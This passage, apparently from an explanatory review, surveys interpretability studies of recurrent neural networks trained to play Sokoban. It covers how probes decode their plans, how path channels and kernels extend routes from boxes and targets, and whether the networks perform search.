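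The evidence for evaluation is a collection of examples. In some, the decoded plan sends two boxes to the same target and then reassigns one of them. In five others, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route during play, and the plan changed to go around it each time. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five levels. Routes between boxes and targets also formed on boards with no agent, though they sometimes disappeared later. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand and chose which to show, so the examples show that such revisions happen but not how often. The network trained by Taufeeque and colleagues failed to reassign a box on one level, where it tried indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target.

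The evidence against search is mostly that researchers didn't find it. A probe on the network's whole memory recovered its estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but when the researchers looked at separate squares, they found no sign of different values for different plans. The amount of waiting a level required was also only weakly related to how much effort A*, a standard search algorithm, needed on the same level. The network could be comparing plans in a form that the probe can't detect, or using a different rule of thumb from A*.

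In Sokoban, the shorter of two workable routes usually scores higher because every step loses points. An agent that picks the shorter route might have compared the two, or it might have finished planning the shorter one first. The detour levels can't distinguish between these explanations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the second group, traces the process in the network's weights and supports the account that routes grow from both ends.

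### Other networks and another game

Both groups tested networks of other sizes, as well as ResNets, which process the board in a single pass and have no memory between moves. In the table, DRC(9,1) has nine layers that run once per move, and DRC(1,9) has one layer that runs nine times per move.

| Network | Group | Can a probe read the directions? | Does editing them work? | Does waiting help? |
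|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | Yes | Yes, better for the agent than for boxes | Solves 0.8% more medium levels |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | Yes, but only in layers 6 to 9 | Yes, with vectors four times as strong | Solves 5.3% more medium levels |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | Yes, best in the middle layers | Yes, best in the first layer | Cannot use it |
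| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes, with an F1 score of 72.3% for boxes | Not reported | Yes |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes, with an F1 score of 84.5% for boxes | Not reported | Cannot use it |

An agent therefore needs neither repeated ticks nor memory to form a plan. A ResNet seems to build its plan from layer to layer and has to start again on every move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan did not improve as the game went on, unlike the DRC's. They refer to a causal plan in the ResNet in their introduction, but their results for it come only from probes, so the causal evidence is from Bush and colleagues.

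In the larger ResNet, edits worked best in the first layer, although probes decoded the plan more accurately in later layers. An early edit may have more effect because all the layers after it can use it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the DRC on boards of other sizes. Its final stage accepts only 10 by 10 boards (including the outer wall), so they replaced that stage with probes that read the next move from the network's memory. Without retraining, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It solved a zigzag design at sizes up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger versions, however long it waited.

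The evidence from other games is much weaker. Guez and colleagues reported high scores in several, including a version of Pac-Man and some Atari games, but tested extra thinking time only in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the agent directions found in Sokoban. They then tried other targets and could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost. This is only weak evidence of planning, because they chose the 16-step version after the original had failed and didn't edit the paths. Mini PacMan is also played on a grid, and the network again had a memory for each square, which makes a plan much easier to locate than in a language model.

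### How independent are the two studies?

The two groups trained separate networks on different inputs, one on a symbolic board and the other on an image with one pixel per square, and one network was trained for eight times as long as the other. Finding the same kind of plan in both makes it unlikely that the plan was an accident of one training run. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports similar results from four more runs.

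The studies' methods are less separate than their agents. Taufeeque and colleagues took the structure of their probes and both sets of directions from Bush and colleagues, so both studies could miss the same things. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation, is an author of both papers. But Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels and a different intervention, and reported weaker effects and a different view of search, so their study did not simply confirm the first result.

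The thinking-time effect has the most independent support, since neither group included anyone from the original DeepMind team. Taufeeque and colleagues describe reproducing the network as challenging, and their DRC(1,1) did not match the published learning curve. The original authors also confirmed to them that some parameter counts in the 2019 paper were typographical errors.

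## Sokoban: how the network builds its plan

The probes showed that the DRC's memory holds a planned direction for many squares of the board, but not how those directions get there. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains much of this by examining the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network builds pieces of a route outward from the boxes and the targets, one square at a time. It erases pieces that run into walls, and where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

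They applied a second method to the DRC(3,3) network that the group had released with its 2024 paper and whose plan the group had already decoded.

### Channels and kernels

The network is small enough to inspect piece by piece. It has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues.

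Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is the board-shaped grid formed by taking one of those 32 numbers at every square, so the network has 96 channels.

A kernel is a 3 by 3 grid of weights that links one channel to another. To update a square, the network multiplies the first channel's values at that square and its eight neighbours by the corresponding weights and adds the results. It uses the same weights everywhere on the board. For example, suppose a kernel has a weight of 0.8 for the square above and 0 for the rest. If the channel holds a 1 at a single square and 0 elsewhere, the kernel puts 0.8 on the square below. Applying the kernel again to this result puts 0.64 on the next square down.

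The full update combines four such sums, called gates:

h = o × tanh(f × c + i × j)

Here *h* is the layer's new output, *c* is a memory carried over from the previous tick, and *f*, *i*, *j* and *o* are the gates. To see which parts matter, the researchers replaced each with its average value. Replacing *i*, *j*, *o* or *h* left the network unable to solve any level, while replacing *c* lowered performance by 21% and replacing *f* lowered it by 3%. The researchers mostly left *c* out of their analysis, which makes the account simpler but omits something the network uses on harder levels.

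### A channel for each direction

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What activity on a square stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will step off this square in the channel's direction |
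| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | A target, and sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the path channels. Box and agent movements also have separate short-term channels, for up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, for about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when it plans to move two boxes through the same square. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The short-term "right" channel is active at that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while the long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Once the agent makes the first push, the new image of the board cancels the "right" value. This ends the suppression, and "down" moves into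 the short-term channel.

To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's values from the objects on the board and the moves the agent later made. For the box channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real values, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the objects alone. The channels therefore carry information about future moves, although the labels leave much of their activity unexplained.

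The researchers also measured how well the channels predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead. Given one square where a particular push will happen and another where it won't, the channel is more active on the first over 95% of the time. This measure is more lenient than the F1 score used for the probes, because most squares are far from any route and easy to rule out.

### A route on a small board

In this invented example, walls surround a 4-by-4 board. The player is at A1, the box at B2 and the target at D4. The arrows show which box-movement channels are active once the network has found two routes.

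| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | | | |
| **2** | | box ↓ → | → | ↓ |
| **3** | | ↓ | | ↓ |
| **4** | | → | → | target |

Leaving out the squares that end up on neither route, the plan forms like this:

1. Kernels that read the board image activate "down" and "right" at the box. Around the target they work against the channel's direction, so "down" becomes active above it at D3 and "right" to its left at C4.
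2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece in a straight line. Forward kernels carry "down" from B2 to B3 and "right" from B2 to C2. Backward kernels carry "down" from D3 up to D2 and "right" from C4 back to B4.
3. The pieces connect, which gives two complete routes. Walls, boxes and targets send negative values to the path channels, so the pieces don't run on past them.
4. "Down" and "right" are both active at the box, and the kernels between them make each suppress the other. "Down" wins.
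5. The agent-movement channels copy "down" from B2 to B1, the square above, because the player has to stand there to push the box down. They also extend a path from the player's square to B1.
6. Next-action channels pick out the direction at the player's own square, which is "right". Others spread that direction over the whole board, and the final stage of the network turns it into a step to the right.

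On the next move, the player is at B1 and pushes the box down. After each move, the new image cancels the part of the plan the agent has carried out.

Turn kernels handle corners that the pieces don't reach by themselves, starting a new direction where a straight piece stops. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so the network usually goes straight for as long as it can.

The fourth step works even when the two routes are equally good. Suppose both directions start at 0.5. At each update, "down" becomes 2 times its own value minus 0.9 times the value of "right", and "right" becomes 1.9 times its own value minus 0.9 times the value of "down". If values can't leave the range from 0 to 1, they develop as follows:

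| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the real network too, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. Both were visible after the first tick, but "down" won within the first few moves. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The demonstration is clear, but it comes from only this one level.

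### Backing out of a dead end

The extension kernels also let the network abandon a route. A wall puts a negative value on the square where a route hits it, and the extension kernels that work in the opposite direction carry that value back along the route. Forward kernels therefore erase parts of a route that backward kernels grew from a target, and backward kernels erase parts that forward kernels grew from a box.

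The researchers traced this process on a 20-by-20 level. A piece of the plan growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the straight kernels are stronger than the turn kernels. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative value at the second wall spread back and weakened the route at the junction, so the other branch could grow and connect with the piece coming from the box. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

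They repeated this on moves from 512 levels, using cases where part of a plan had lost more than half its activation just after the value at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as suppressing a competing direction.

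The test slightly favors the explanation, because changing a negative value to a positive one removes the signal to retreat but also adds support for the route. Setting the value to zero would have separated the two effects.

### Editing and erasing the channels

To test whether the agent follows the channels, the researchers edited them to produce a move other than the one it was about to make. They did this for 10,000 moves and counted a success if any of the alternatives worked. The 2024 study used the same best-case measure, so the results for its probes are comparable.

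| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, with a probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, with a probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about planning, because these channels come just before the output. For box directions, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. For agent directions, the channels did much better than the probe, but their score is still much lower than for boxes. This is probably because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

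Another experiment tested where the network keeps its plan between moves. The researchers replaced the stored values in a group of channels with the values the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. Because these last two groups are the same size, the comparison is good evidence that most of the plan kept between moves is in the path channels.

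These results support the probe findings with evidence that more probing could not provide. Researchers train a probe on the agent's later moves, so the probe may construct a direction that the network itself does not represent, but they can read a path channel directly. The kernels also apply to every board, whereas the earlier evidence that plans grow from both ends came from examples that Bush and colleagues chose.

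However, the neat pattern of forward and backward extension appears in averages over many kernels. The researchers also show individual kernels for "down" and note that most don't match the pattern. The averages may therefore describe the overall effect better than how any one kernel works.

### Repairing a failure on large boards

The mechanism also explains why, in the 2024 study, the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that activations faded as a route got longer. In the invented kernel with a weight of 0.8, a value of 1 would fall to about 0.11 after ten squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2, to 0.96, would leave about 0.66.

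When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares. It also solved the dead-end level at 40 by 40, although without the change it had failed at 30 by 30. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because random damage would be unlikely to let the network solve levels it had always failed. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that other kernels also help maintain a plan. A factor of 1.4 was too large, and the plan on a 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop.

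### Is it a search algorithm?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm needs. The table compares the network with A*, which the group also used for comparison in 2024.

| Part | A* applied to Sokoban | The DRC |
|---|---|---|
| State | The positions of the player and all the boxes together | A separate route for each box, spread over the squares |
| Transition model | Rules that give the board after each move | Kernels that encode which square a push leads to |
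| What to explore next | The lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance left | Straight lines before turns, plus preferences nobody has explained |
| Which plan to follow | The shortest complete plan | The direction with the strongest activation |

Among textbook algorithms, the DRC's planning is closest to bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two sides meet. The DRC does this for several boxes at once. Unlike a textbook search, it doesn't seem to represent the whole board as it would look after each push. This matters because moving one box can block another. The researchers also can't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes.

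The last row is the weakest match. The earlier version of the paper describes activation strength as analogous to a value function, a measure of how good each plan is. The slides call it "sort of a value function", and the published abstract omits the term. The published abstract also states that the kernels represent only "part of a learned transition model".

One experiment shows why the more cautious wording is better. The researchers set the network's memory to contain most of two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The agent loses reward with every step, so if the network had been choosing by value, it should have taken the shorter route both times.

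The network normally takes short routes because they connect first. This answers a question that the detour levels in the earlier studies left open, although the evidence comes from one level with an artificial starting state. Activation strength reflects whether a route is blocked, so the network evaluates its plans in Bush and colleagues' sense. But it doesn't meet the 2024 study's definition of search, which requires picking the plan with the best outcome.

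The researchers also present the network as the first known agent that is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. That description depends on the same disputed step, since a system that follows whichever workable route connects first is optimising only in a loose sense.

### Unexplained behaviour

Pieces of a route tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. The researchers don't know how this works. Sometimes a small change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, makes the network choose a different plan. The agent may also push one box part of the way, move another and then return to the first, apparently to save steps.

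Some of this may depend on the 21 unlabelled channels, which seem to matter more on difficult levels. The account therefore explains how the network finds a route for a box better than how it solves a level with four boxes, where the order of the pushes can determine whether it succeeds.

### Other trained agents

The researchers analyzed one trained network in detail and also looked for the same parts in four more DRC(3,3) agents from separate training runs. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 box-movement and agent-movement channels in each, though it matched the hand labels on the original network only moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7%. In all four agents, the averaged kernels extended routes forward and backward, and most of the agents also had the pattern that makes directions compete. The parts are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. The researchers don't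 report repeating the edits on these agents, so it is less certain that all of them use the parts in the same way.

The evidence from other network designs comes only from probes. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), none of whom had worked on the earlier Sokoban studies, trained recurrent Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per move. They used the method from Bush and colleagues to decode the future steps of four agents, which had one, two, four and eight layers. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. This independently supports the finding that such agents build a plan over time, but they didn't edit the plans or examine the kernels.

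Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not the original answers or web access. Chung is an author of both papers. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings, doing best on those that came from probes. They failed to find that the network plans from both ends. The result is better evidence about the AI agents than about the network, and the original paper may have been in the models' training data. Still, the result fits the history of the human research, in which researchers decoded the plan before explaining how the network builds it.

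*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short report on work at FAR.AI from 2023, describes a similar network that learned a different method. It solves mazes by filling in dead ends until only the path between the two goals remains. A convolutional network therefore doesn't have to extend routes from both ends, and a readable plan in another Sokoban agent doesn't show that the agent builds it as the DRC does. The agents trained by Anokhin and colleagues would be good ones to check, because they also use 3 by 3 kernels and keep a memory for each square.
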